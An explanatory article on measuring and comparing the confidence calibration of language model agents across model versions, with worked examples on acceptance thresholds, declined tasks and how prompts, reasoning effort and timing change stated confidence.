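# Comparing confidence calibration across successive language model versions

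## What does calibration mean when a language model agent makes decisions?

Confidence calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the forecast events happen. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 70 of every 100 days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that today's definition matches the statistician A. P. Dawid's 1982 description of a "well-calibrated" forecaster.

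A large language model, a program that generates text, can also attach a probability to its own answers, and researchers can check that probability in the same way. The check matters more when the model works as an agent, which carries out tasks over several steps, often with tools such as a code interpreter or a search engine. An agent must decide whether to take on a task, submit its work or ask a person for help, and these decisions all depend on how likely it is to succeed. Developers regularly replace their models, and a newer version may solve more tasks while estimating its chances of success less accurately. A version here means one release in a developer's line of models, run with stated settings (prompt, tools, reasoning effort), because changing the settings can also change the model's confidence.

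### One decision from start to finish

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) study a very simple agent decision. The model plays a software contractor. The evaluators show it a Python programming task and tell it that a correct submission earns $1 and an incorrect one costs $1. The model estimates its chance of solving the task in a single attempt, from 0% to 100%, and answers YES or NO to the contract. If it answers YES, it writes the code, which must pass all the task's tests to count as correct. After a NO, its balance stays the same and the evaluators offer it the next contract.

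The record of such a decision has four entries: the task, the confidence c (a number from 0 to 1), the choice to accept or decline, and the outcome Y (1 for success, 0 for failure). A comparison of two versions starts from a table with one row for each task and version. Y is missing from every row where the agent declined.

### Calibration, accuracy and discrimination

An agent is perfectly calibrated if

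P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p

for every confidence p that it uses. Take all the decisions on which its confidence was p, and a share p of them succeeds. Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, to use the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 80 should be correct. Nobody can verify the equation exactly from a finite sample, since confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, so evaluators usually group nearby values into bins and compare confidence with success inside each bin. The expected calibration error, or ECE, averages those differences.

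The probability in the definition is taken over a set of tasks, so a model's calibration can differ from one kind of task to another. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models on trivia questions to predict whether they would know the answer. On arithmetic, story completion and code, the predictions still helped distinguish questions a model could answer from those it could not, but the predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated.

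Measuring an agent's calibration also requires deciding what counts as the outcome. An agent can be calibrated at each step without being calibrated over the whole task, as Lin and colleagues show with a coin example. Suppose a task requires two steps to succeed, and both succeed exactly when the same fair coin lands heads. A confidence of 1/2 at each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 1/4 for the whole task, but the task succeeds half the time. If the second step instead succeeds only on tails, the product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) therefore define calibration over the agent's entire run, with the task's success or failure as the outcome. From here on, Y denotes that outcome.

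Accuracy, the share of all attempts that succeed, is distinct from calibration, and a gain in accuracy does not show whether calibration has improved or worsened. Guo and colleagues compared an older image-recognition network of 5 layers with a newer one of 110 layers. The newer network classified more images correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. However, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some later families of networks are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

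Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. Lin and colleagues point out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it always reports its own average accuracy. But its confidence is then the same for every decision, so the user can't use it to tell which decisions will fail. Useful confidence also needs discrimination, which is the ability to separate decisions that succeed from those that fail.

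Suppose three agents face the same 100 tasks, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each agent succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, so all three have an overall accuracy of 60%.

| Agent | Confidence on easy tasks | Confidence on hard tasks | Calibrated? | Separates easy from hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | no |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.99 | 0.80 | no, overconfident | yes |

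B and C rank the tasks identically, so a measure that depends only on ranking, such as the AUROC, gives them the same score. C's fault is also easier to fix than A's. Anyone who knows C's record can read its 0.99 as 0.90 and its 0.80 as 0.30, which gives the same confidences as B. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) applies this sort of correction by rescaling the models' probabilities on a separate set of 1,000 questions to bring confidence closer to accuracy. This leaves the AUROC unchanged. Relabelling doesn't help with A, because it can't split A's single confidence value into two.

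### Where the confidence comes from

So far c has been simply a number. In practice evaluators get it in one of four ways.

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence, which requires only the ability to send it a message. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), an early example, gave the model a prompt of arithmetic questions, each with an answer and a percentage, and had it fill in the last percentage. More recently, *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) showed the model the question and its own full response and asked for a score from 0 to 100.

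The second source is token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each one. A common score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which keeps long answers from scoring low just because they are long. The score depends heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and found an average token score of 0.149 when only the question came before the answer, and 0.732 when the prompt that had produced the answer came before it.

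Evaluators can also ask the model the same question many times and take the share of samples that give the most frequent answer as its confidence. Researchers call this self-consistency, but a model can repeat the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs with 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. When at least 80% of the samples from OpenAI's gpt-4.1 agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

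Finally, in P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced, the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is true or false. Its confidence is the probability it gives to "True". *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) divides this probability by the combined probability of "True" and "False", so that the normalized probabilities of the two sum to one.

Token probabilities, agreement and P(True) can only be measured once an answer exists, so they suit the decision whether to submit finished work. For the decision whether to take on a task, the evaluator needs a measure of confidence from before the attempt, usually a number the model states. It is also unclear which of these measures an agent's behaviour follows. Kumaran and colleagues gave four models the option of not answering and found that token probabilities and stated confidence each helped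 to predict when a model would abstain, although stated confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Claims about a version's confidence are therefore incomplete unless they specify which measure was used.

### When an agent should accept

Let success earn R, let failure cost L, and let declining earn nothing. An agent that succeeds with probability c can expect

cR − (1 − c)L

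from accepting. This is positive when c(R + L) is greater than L, so the agent should accept when

c > L / (R + L).

In Barkan and colleagues' setup, success earns $1 and failure loses $1, so the threshold is 0.5. The rule assumes an agent that cares only about the average result; a risk-averse agent will require a higher probability of success. If every attempt costs k in computing time, the threshold rises to (L + k)/(R + L). If declining means calling in a person at a cost of d, it falls to (L − d)/(R + L).

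*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the rule in reverse, setting the confidence threshold first and deriving the penalty from it. It proposes that tests state a threshold t in their instructions, give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. Answering then has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the model's confidence is above t. For t = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper lists, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. In the notation above, L and the threshold are then both 0, so a model loses nothing by guessing on every question.

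Language models do seem to decide in roughly this way. Barkan and colleagues found that a cut-off on stated confidence correctly predicted nearly all of the models' choices to accept or decline. However, the rule can only be as good as the confidence estimates it uses.

Suppose an agent gains 1 for each success and loses 3 for each failure, so a task is worth accepting only if the chance of success is above 3/4. Agent C, from the table above, reports 0.80 on a hard task and accepts it, since by its own estimate the task is worth 0.80 − 0.20 × 3 = +0.20. The real chance of success is 0.30, so the real value is 0.30 − 0.70 × 3 = −1.80. All three agents are equally good at the tasks, but their totals over the 100 tasks differ. C gains 30 on the easy half, loses 90 on the hard half and ends at −60. Agent B accepts only the easy tasks and ends at +30. Agent A never reports more than 0.60, so it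 declines everything and ends at 0.

### What changes with a new version

In many deployments, a person or a program outside the model sets the threshold based on experience with the current version, so the threshold can fail when the version changes, even if the new version is better calibrated. An operator running agent C would soon notice the losses and might require a confidence above 0.95. C's confidence is 0.99 on easy tasks and 0.80 on hard ones, so only the easy tasks pass and the operator earns 30. Now suppose the developer replaces C with B, which is better calibrated and equally capable. B's highest confidence is 0.90, so it accepts no tasks under the old threshold and the earnings drop to zero. Replacing B with C while leaving the threshold at 0.75 turns a gain of 30 into a loss of 60.

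The same agreement cut-off can produce different error rates in models with similar accuracy. In Ding's data, gpt-4.1 and the smaller gpt-4.1-mini have nearly the same accuracy on GPQA (48% and 52%), though they are two sizes within one family rather than successive versions. An operator who trusts any answer with an agreement of at least 0.8 would accept 62% of gpt-4.1-mini's answers, of which 36% are wrong, and 77% of gpt-4.1's answers, of which 48% are wrong.

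What the operator needs to know about the two versions can be put precisely. Each version, on a given population of tasks, has a joint distribution of confidence and outcome, P_old(c, Y) and P_new(c, Y), and the comparison asks how the two differ. Either one splits into two factors:

P(c, Y) = P(c) × P(Y | c).

P(c) is how often the version uses each level of confidence, and P(Y | c) is how often it succeeds at that level. Calibration is a property of P(Y | c), but the average result per offered task under a threshold t depends on both. That average is the sum of P(c = p) × [P(Y = 1 | c = p) × (R + L) − L] over all confidence levels p above t. For agent C at a threshold of 0.75, this is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−1.8) = −0.6 per task, or the −60 from before.

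### The missing outcomes of declined tasks

Estimating these distributions requires an outcome for every task, but a deployed agent produces outcomes only for the tasks it accepts. If agent C's threshold is 0.95, its operator can learn from the log that C succeeds on 90% of the tasks where its confidence is 0.99. The log has no outcomes for tasks where C's confidence is 0.80, so the operator cannot tell from it how many of those C could solve.

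The gap is more misleading in a comparison, because two versions with different confidence accept different tasks. At a threshold of 0.75, B succeeds on 90% of its logged tasks and C on 60%. The whole difference comes from which tasks each version accepted, but a reader of the two logs would conclude that B is a much stronger agent.

An evaluator can estimate how declined tasks would have turned out by having the agent attempt them anyway. Barkan and colleagues first ran the models on the whole task set, then drew the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed (with small adjustments for two models released later), so they knew how a declined contract would have ended. Kumaran and colleagues put 1,000 multiple-choice questions to each model with no option to abstain, recorded answers and confidence, and then asked the same questions with abstention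 allowed. Both designs assume that the recorded attempt turns out as the declined one would have, which is plausible for a short question but less certain for a long task with tools, where a second run may take another path. They also multiply the cost, and Zhang and colleagues describe every agent run as expensive because it takes model computation, tool calls and human grading. If attempting every declined task costs too much, the evaluator can have the agent attempt a random sample of them and weight each result by the number of declined tasks it represents.

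## Why can mean confidence and acceptance rates miss a difference between versions?

Mean confidence is the average of the probabilities an agent reports, and the acceptance rate is the share of offered tasks it takes on. An operator can compute both on a new version's first day because neither requires knowing how any task turned out. Two versions can match on both measures and still differ widely in calibration and in how much they earn.

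The reason is visible in the formulas. For an agent that accepts whenever its confidence is at least t,

mean confidence = the sum of p × P(c = p) over all p,

acceptance rate = the sum of P(c = p) over all p ≥ t.

Mean confidence and acceptance rates can miss a difference in calibration because they depend only on P(c), the distribution of confidence, while calibration is a property of P(Y | c), where Y is the outcome. Researchers who evaluate forecasts have long separated the two. *Verification of operational solar flare forecast* (2017) calls this split the calibration-refinement factorization and credits it to Murphy and Winkler. According to *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Murphy and Winkler argued in 1987 that any assessment of forecasts should rest on the joint distribution of forecast and observation. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) applies the same distinction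 to sharpness, or how concentrated a forecast is, which depends only on the forecast, whereas calibration also depends on the observations.

### Two versions with identical summaries

Suppose versions A and B (unrelated to the three agents above) each decide whether to accept the same 1,000 task offers. Each reports a confidence of 0.9 on 500 offers and 0.3 on the other 500, and accepts an offer if its confidence is at least 0.5. An evaluator then has both versions attempt every task, including the declined ones, and counts the successes. A success earns $1 and a failure costs $1.

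| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes among the 500 offers at 0.9 | 450 (90%) | 350 (70%) |
| Successes among the 500 offers at 0.3 | 150 (30%) | 250 (50%) |
| Mean confidence | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Acceptance rate | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy over all 1,000 offers | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) | 0 | 0 |
| Success rate on accepted tasks | 90% | 70% |
| Earnings from accepted tasks | $400 | $200 |

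Mean confidence is (500 × 0.9 + 500 × 0.3) / 1,000 = 0.60 for both versions, and each would succeed on 600 of the 1,000 tasks. But of the 500 tasks each version accepts, A succeeds on 450 and fails on 50, while B succeeds on 350 and fails on 150.

Version B earns $200, the same as if it accepted all 1,000 offers and had 600 successes and 400 failures, because half of the tasks it declines would have succeeded. Version A would also earn $200 by accepting everything, but it earns $200 more by declining tasks it is likely to fail.

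The difference grows with the cost of failure. If a failure costs $3, the acceptance threshold is 0.75, and both versions still accept the same 500 offers. A earns $450 − $150 = $300, and B loses $100.

More extreme cases are possible with the same mean confidence, acceptance rate, accuracy and confidence gap. If a model would succeed on 600 of 1,000 offers and accepts 500, the accepted offers could include anywhere from 100 to 500 successes. If each success earns $1 and each failure loses $1, its earnings could range from −$300 to $500.

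### Opposite errors cancel in the mean

The confidence gap is an average of signed errors:

gap = the sum of P(c = p) × [p − P(Y = 1 | c = p)] over all p.

Version B is overconfident by 0.20 when it reports 0.9 and underconfident by 0.20 when it reports 0.3. It uses each value half the time, so its overall gap is 0.5 × 0.20 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe this weakness in medical risk prediction. Their paper *Calibration* (2019) lists four increasingly strict levels of calibration, the least strict of which requires the average predicted risk to match the overall event rate. B meets that standard but fails the stricter one used here, which requires agreement at each level of confidence.

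Errors of opposite sign also occur in real models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on LifeEval. In this test, the model receives a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The actual probability comes from US life tables. For the 1-year range, the hardest, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, average confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. In an average over the whole test, overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones offset each other.

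On LifeEval, two models from different developers, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had similar mean confidence (63.7% and 63.6%) and similar scores (53.3% and 53.8%), so their confidence gaps were close, at 10.4 and 9.8 percentage points. Their expected calibration errors differed more, at 12.4 and 9.8 points. Gemini's error equals its gap, which happens when all the bins err in the same direction. DeepSeek-V3's error is 2 points larger than its gap because underconfidence in some bins offset part of the overconfidence in others. OpenAI's o3 had a gap of only −0.1 points and a small expected calibration error of 2.9 points.

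The expected calibration error takes absolute differences, so errors in different bins don't cancel. But it doesn't show the direction of the errors, and *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) points out that a nonzero value can come from a mix of over- and underconfidence.

### A threshold keeps only one fact about confidence

The acceptance rate records only which side of the threshold each confidence falls on. Version A would accept the same offers if it reported 0.51 instead of 0.9 and 0.49 instead of 0.3. Knowing the mean as well does not show how far each confidence is from the threshold. A version that reported 0.8 on 500 offers and 0.4 on the rest would still have a mean confidence of 0.60 and an acceptance rate of 50%.

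An acceptance rate that matches the share of solvable tasks also doesn't show that an agent is choosing well. In the contract experiment of Barkan and colleagues, the model can solve half of the offered tasks. If it predicts its successes perfectly, it accepts 50% of the contracts and earns an average of $0.50 per offer. If it decides by coin flip, it still accepts about half of them but earns nothing on average, the same as if it accepted all or none.

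Agents can follow different decision rules without a clear difference in their overall acceptance rates. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses a variant to distinguish a memorised cut-off from one computed from the payoffs. Both rules reject offers below 30 points and accept offers above 40, so they differ only between those values. R1-Distill was the only tested model whose cut-off matched the payoffs. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. An overall rejection rate can obscure this difference because it combines decisions in the 30 to 40 point range with all the others.

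Counting failures per offered task does not solve the problem either. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, without improving any decision. Suppose version B turned down a random half of the offers it now accepts. Its failures would fall from about 150 to 75, but 70% of its accepted tasks would still succeed and its earnings would drop to about $100. Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead report coverage (the share of questions answered) separately from risk (the share of those answers that are wrong), and compare the risk of two systems at the same coverage. Versions A and B have the same coverage, so their risks of 10% and 30% can be compared directly.

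### Equal coverage with very different error rates

Risk at equal coverage varies widely among real models. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) reports each model's accuracy on the items it was most confident about. When only the top 30% of items were kept, Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% to 98.7%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85.3% to 55.1%. When only the top 10% were kept, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was just 11.3%.

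The same model can also vary this much from one set of tasks to another. Jev, a decision model made by TypeSafe AI, receives a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns its choice with a probability for each option. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested it on 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or intend. They then kept only the answers to which Jev gave a probability of at least 0.90. This left about 47% of the answers on both the ToMATO benchmark (651 of 1,396) and SimpleToM (418 of 891), but 12 of the kept answers (1.8%) were wrong on ToMATO, compared with 146 (34.9%) on SimpleToM.

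Because this example compares benchmarks rather than versions, it shows that reliability can differ greatly at the same coverage, but not that replacing a model causes such a difference. With every answer kept, Jev's error rate was already 40.9% on SimpleToM and 16.4% on ToMATO, so keeping a random 47% of the answers on each would also have given unequal error rates. Still, the cut-off reduced the error rate by about nine-tenths on ToMATO and only about a seventh on SimpleToM.

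On a third benchmark, OpenToM, Jev's error rate over all answers was 40.0%, close to its rate on SimpleToM. When Chung and colleagues kept only the most confident 49% or so of answers on each benchmark, the error rate was 23.3% on OpenToM and 35.3% on SimpleToM. This resembles the case of versions A and B, because accuracy and coverage are similar but success among the accepted answers differs. Pooled results don't show these differences between benchmarks. At the 0.90 cut-off, Jev kept 57% of its answers overall, and 13% of those were wrong. Chung and colleagues treat 0.90 as a descriptive cut-off and warn that it is not a validated policy for accepting answers.

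### The summaries can change while calibration stays the same

Someone who sees only mean confidence and acceptance rate might also mistake an improvement in ability for growing overconfidence. Suppose version A's successor improves on 300 of the 500 tasks that A declines, succeeding on 90% of them and reporting 0.9 confidence. It now reports 0.9 on 800 offers, of which 720 would succeed, and 0.3 on 200, of which 60 would succeed. Its mean confidence is 0.78 instead of 0.60, and its acceptance rate is 80% instead of 50%. Both versions are perfectly calibrated, but the newer one succeeds more often, with an accuracy of 78% and earnings of 720 − 80 = $640.

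A calibrated version's mean confidence must equal its accuracy. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* states the relation generally, saying that if predictions are calibrated at every level of risk, the average prediction matches the overall event rate. If P(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every p, averaging both sides over P(c) gives accuracy on the left and mean confidence on the right. So if the successor's accuracy had risen to 78% while its mean confidence stayed at 0.60, it could not have been calibrated.

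The acceptance rate can change even when accuracy and mean confidence do not. A calibrated version that reported 0.60 on every offer would match version A on both figures, but it would accept all 1,000 offers and earn $200.

### Workload, cost and a first alarm

The acceptance rate is the right number for planning workload. If 1,000 offers arrive each day, version A attempts 500 and leaves 500 for people or other systems. Its successor attempts 800 and leaves 200. If each attempt takes the same computing time, the operator can estimate the extra time needed per day, before any outcomes arrive, by multiplying that time by 300.

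A medical example from Van Calster and colleagues shows how large such a change can be. QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham both predict a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and separate high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well (AUROC 0.771 and 0.776). But at the usual threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham selects 206. A health service that switched between them could predict the change in its workload from these rates alone. Researchers needed the outcomes of 2 million patients to learn which model was closer to the truth, and found that NICE Framingham overestimated the risk.

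Mean confidence can also help with planning, but only if the version is calibrated. Versions A and B both have a mean confidence of 0.9 on accepted tasks, so an operator would expect 450 successes from 500 attempts with either one. Version A succeeds 450 times, but version B succeeds only 350 times.

Both summaries can also give the operator a first warning that something has changed. If either number shifts when two versions receive the same offers, the newer version's confidence or decisions have changed, and the operator should find out how. Tracking both helps because the acceptance rate depends on the agent's threshold as well as its confidence. In Barkan and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was offered nine contracts in sequence and could see its earlier successes and failures. It came to accept far fewer contracts over the series, but its mean confidence fell much less, which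 they interpret as a sign of strong risk aversion.

Replacing version A with version B would not set off this alarm. The operator would first notice the change when only 70% of accepted tasks with a confidence of 0.9 succeeded. The operator would not detect B's underconfidence until someone had B attempt some of the tasks it declines.

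## How should confidence be collected so that two versions can be compared?

An evaluator has to collect confidence from both versions in the same way, because changing how they ask for it can change the numbers more than switching versions does. The table lists the choices that matter, what to keep the same for both versions, and what to publish with the results.

| Choice | Hold fixed for both versions | Report |
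|---|---|---|
| Confidence question | wording, scale, position in the prompt | the full prompt; each version's most common values |
| Reasoning effort | the setting, ideally at two levels | the setting; average reasoning tokens used |
| Temperature | a value both versions accept | the value; number of runs |
| Tools | the same tools with the same access | how often each version used them |
| Step budget | maximum steps, time and cost | steps used; share of runs that hit the limit |
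| Moment of asking | the same point, with the same information visible | the point; whether the working agent or a separate one gives the estimate |
| Refusals and unreadable answers | one rule, chosen before the runs | counts of each; results under a second rule |

### Wording and scale

Evaluators usually ask for a number from 0 to 100, but models use very little of that range. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on three benchmarks and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often reported 95 and was right 85% of the time when it did. If a new version usually reported 100 where the old one reported 95, its mean confidence could rise by almost 5 points even if it separated easy tasks from hard ones exactly as before.

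The scale also affects how far apart two models appear. Dai and Wang found that every model's confidence separated right from wrong answers better on a 0–20 scale than on the usual 0–100 scale, but by different amounts. Their measure equals 1 when confidence captures all the available information about which answers are right. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Llama 4 Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89, so the gap between them shrank from 0.10 to 0.06. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models kept answering near the top. If a model reports 90 on both the 0–100 and 60–100 scales, its confidence is 0.90 on the first but (90 − 60)/(100 − 60) = 0.75 on the second.

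Small changes in wording also affect stated confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven versions of the confidence request, with different scales and with "probability", "certainty" or "confidence" as the key word. These changes shifted stated confidence more than changes to the request for an answer did (stability scores of 0.913 and 0.986, where higher means more stable). If resources allow, an evaluator should repeat the comparison with a second wording and check that the difference between versions keeps the same sign.

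### One prompt, two generations

Two versions can respond differently to the same prompt, so keeping the prompt fixed doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as judges on 2,700 claims. Each model read a source text and a claim, decided whether the text supported the claim, and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. The plain prompt described the task and explained what each range of confidence means. Hsiao's modified prompt added a warning that the model had been consistently overconfident in the past, and an instruction to argue for "True" and then for "False" before deciding.

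The recipe lowered the calibration error of all ten models, but balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on true claims and accuracy on false ones) fell by 1.8 points in the five older models and rose by 0.7 points in the five newer ones. Hsiao labels the older group "pre-2025", although it includes GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out in 2025. The warning produced nearly all of the gain in calibration, while both the warning and the debate lowered the older models' accuracy. Hsiao repeated the test on six of the models with an almost entirely different sample of claims and found the same pattern.

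Results for three pairs of models, each pair from a single developer's line, show how this affects a comparison. The calibration error is ECE, computed with the same number of answers in each bin.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, plain prompt | Balanced accuracy, recipe | Calibration error, plain prompt | Calibration error, recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7% | 79.3% | 11.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.4% | 83.0% | 9.7% | 7.6% |
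| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81.3% | 80.1% | 8.4% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 82.0% | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 78.0% | 17.7% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 83.0% | 13.1% | 11.2% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2's calibration error is 1.5 points lower than GPT-4.1's, but with the recipe it is 3.2 points higher. The Claude models reverse in the opposite direction, with Sonnet 4.5's error 0.7 points higher than Sonnet 4's under the plain prompt and 2.6 points lower under the recipe. Only the Gemini pair keeps its order. Hsiao tested whether each model's results changed between prompts, not whether the models differ from each other, so a gap as small as 0.7 points could be noise. Still, an evaluator who used only one prompt could have reported either GPT model, or either Claude model, as the better calibrated, depending on the prompt.

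### The same prompt, or the best prompt for each?

An evaluator who gives both versions the same prompt can see what happens when an operator replaces the model and changes nothing else, which is how many replacements begin. But someone usually wrote that prompt for the old version and adjusted it until that version did well, which puts the new one at a disadvantage.

Tuning the prompt separately for each version shows what each can do when an operator adapts to it, and can change the results considerably. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found only a weak correlation (below 0.5 on Kendall's tau, where 1 means identical order) between model rankings with default prompts and with optimised ones. In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), using the best-performing prompt changed the rankings on five of seven benchmarks. Some models also gain more from tuning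 than others. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), optimisation moved Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite past two models that had started above it, while no method improved GPT-5.6's average. All three papers rank models by task performance, so they support tuning in general but do not show how much it changes calibration.

Tuning also makes it easier for the evaluator to produce a preferred result. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), which tests embedding models (models that turn text into lists of numbers for search and comparison), shows that giving one model its best prompt and the others the default is enough to change the ranking. Both versions therefore need the same candidate prompts and the same number of trials, and the evaluator should choose between prompts using tasks that are not in the final comparison. Otherwise the chosen prompt will look better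 than it is, because it was selected partly for lucky results on the same tasks.

The evaluator must also decide in advance what "best" means. For GPT-4.1, Hsiao's plain prompt gave the highest balanced accuracy of the five tested, but the prompt with only the warning added gave the lowest calibration error (4.0%, at a balanced accuracy of 81.2%). A Brier score would be a reasonable criterion because it reflects both accuracy and calibration.

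The main result should come from the shared prompt when the question is whether to replace a model in an existing system, and from the tuned prompts when the question is which version has better-calibrated confidence. Running both versions with both kinds of prompt takes little extra effort and shows how much the answer depends on the prompt. Switching from the plain prompt to the recipe changes the difference in calibration error between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 by 4.7 points.

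### Reasoning effort and temperature

Many recent models let the user set how much they reason before answering, and a difference in this setting can be mistaken for a difference between versions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured a Brier score of 0.141 for GPT-5 at low effort and 0.117 at its standard setting. If an evaluator ran an old version at low effort and its successor at standard effort, an improvement of that size could come entirely from the setting.

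More reasoning doesn't always improve calibration. *QuantSightBench* (2026) asked models for ranges likely to contain an unknown quantity, and higher effort generally made the ranges both narrower and more reliable, though GPT-5.1 gained little. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) found the opposite when Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted how confident experts were in scientific statements. As its reasoning budget grew from 0 to 384 tokens, its overstatement of the experts' confidence in climate statements rose from 6% to 21.3%. That task concerns other people's confidence, so the result may not apply to an agent's estimate of its own success.

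The same effort label can also stand for different amounts of reasoning in two versions, so the report should include the number of tokens used. Some evaluators instead set the effort through instructions in the prompt. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), for example, tells the model to show no intermediate reasoning in one condition and a structured solution in another. This changes both the prompt and the effort, so their effects cannot be separated.

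Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At 0, the model nearly always picks the most probable token. Dai and Wang used 0 and ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 1.0, so their results for a given model aren't directly comparable. Evaluators can't always match temperatures. Michael and colleagues, for example, could run OpenAI's o3 only at 1.0. When one version has a fixed temperature, the evaluator should run the other at that value too, and repeat the runs, because the results of a single run at 1.0 depend partly on chance. Temperature matters most when confidence is the share of repeated samples that agree, because a higher temperature makes the samples disagree more often and so directly lowers confidence.

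### Before, during and after the work

An agent's confidence also depends on when the evaluator asks for it. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had coding agents built on three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult changes to real software projects. A separate agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the record of the run at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished change, and in one variant it had to look for bugs first.

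| When the agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| At 25% of the steps | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| At 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| At 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Tasks actually solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |

Before starting work, GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 are almost equally overconfident, by 35 and 37 points. Three quarters of the way through, GPT-5.2-Codex is still overconfident by 12 points, while Claude Opus 4.5 is underconfident by 10. These models come from different developers, but two versions of the same model could differ in the same way.

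Falling confidence during a run was not a useful warning of failure, because confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones. Claude's fell slightly more in the successful runs (46 points against 38). In all three models, estimates made before the work were slightly better than reviews made afterwards at separating successes from failures, with AUROCs of 0.62 against 0.58 for GPT, 0.53 against 0.51 for Gemini and 0.64 against 0.55 for Claude. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant.

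Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration among these single estimates after the work. But for GPT it lowered confidence almost equally on successful changes (11 points) and failed ones (12 points), so an operator could get about the same benefit by subtracting a constant from the ordinary review's estimate. For Claude, confidence fell by 8 points on successes and 16 on failures, which would improve discrimination if it held up in a larger sample (p = 0.09). The bug-hunting reviewer also took 23.4 steps on average, compared with 12.7 for the ordinary review, so part of its advantage may come from the extra steps.

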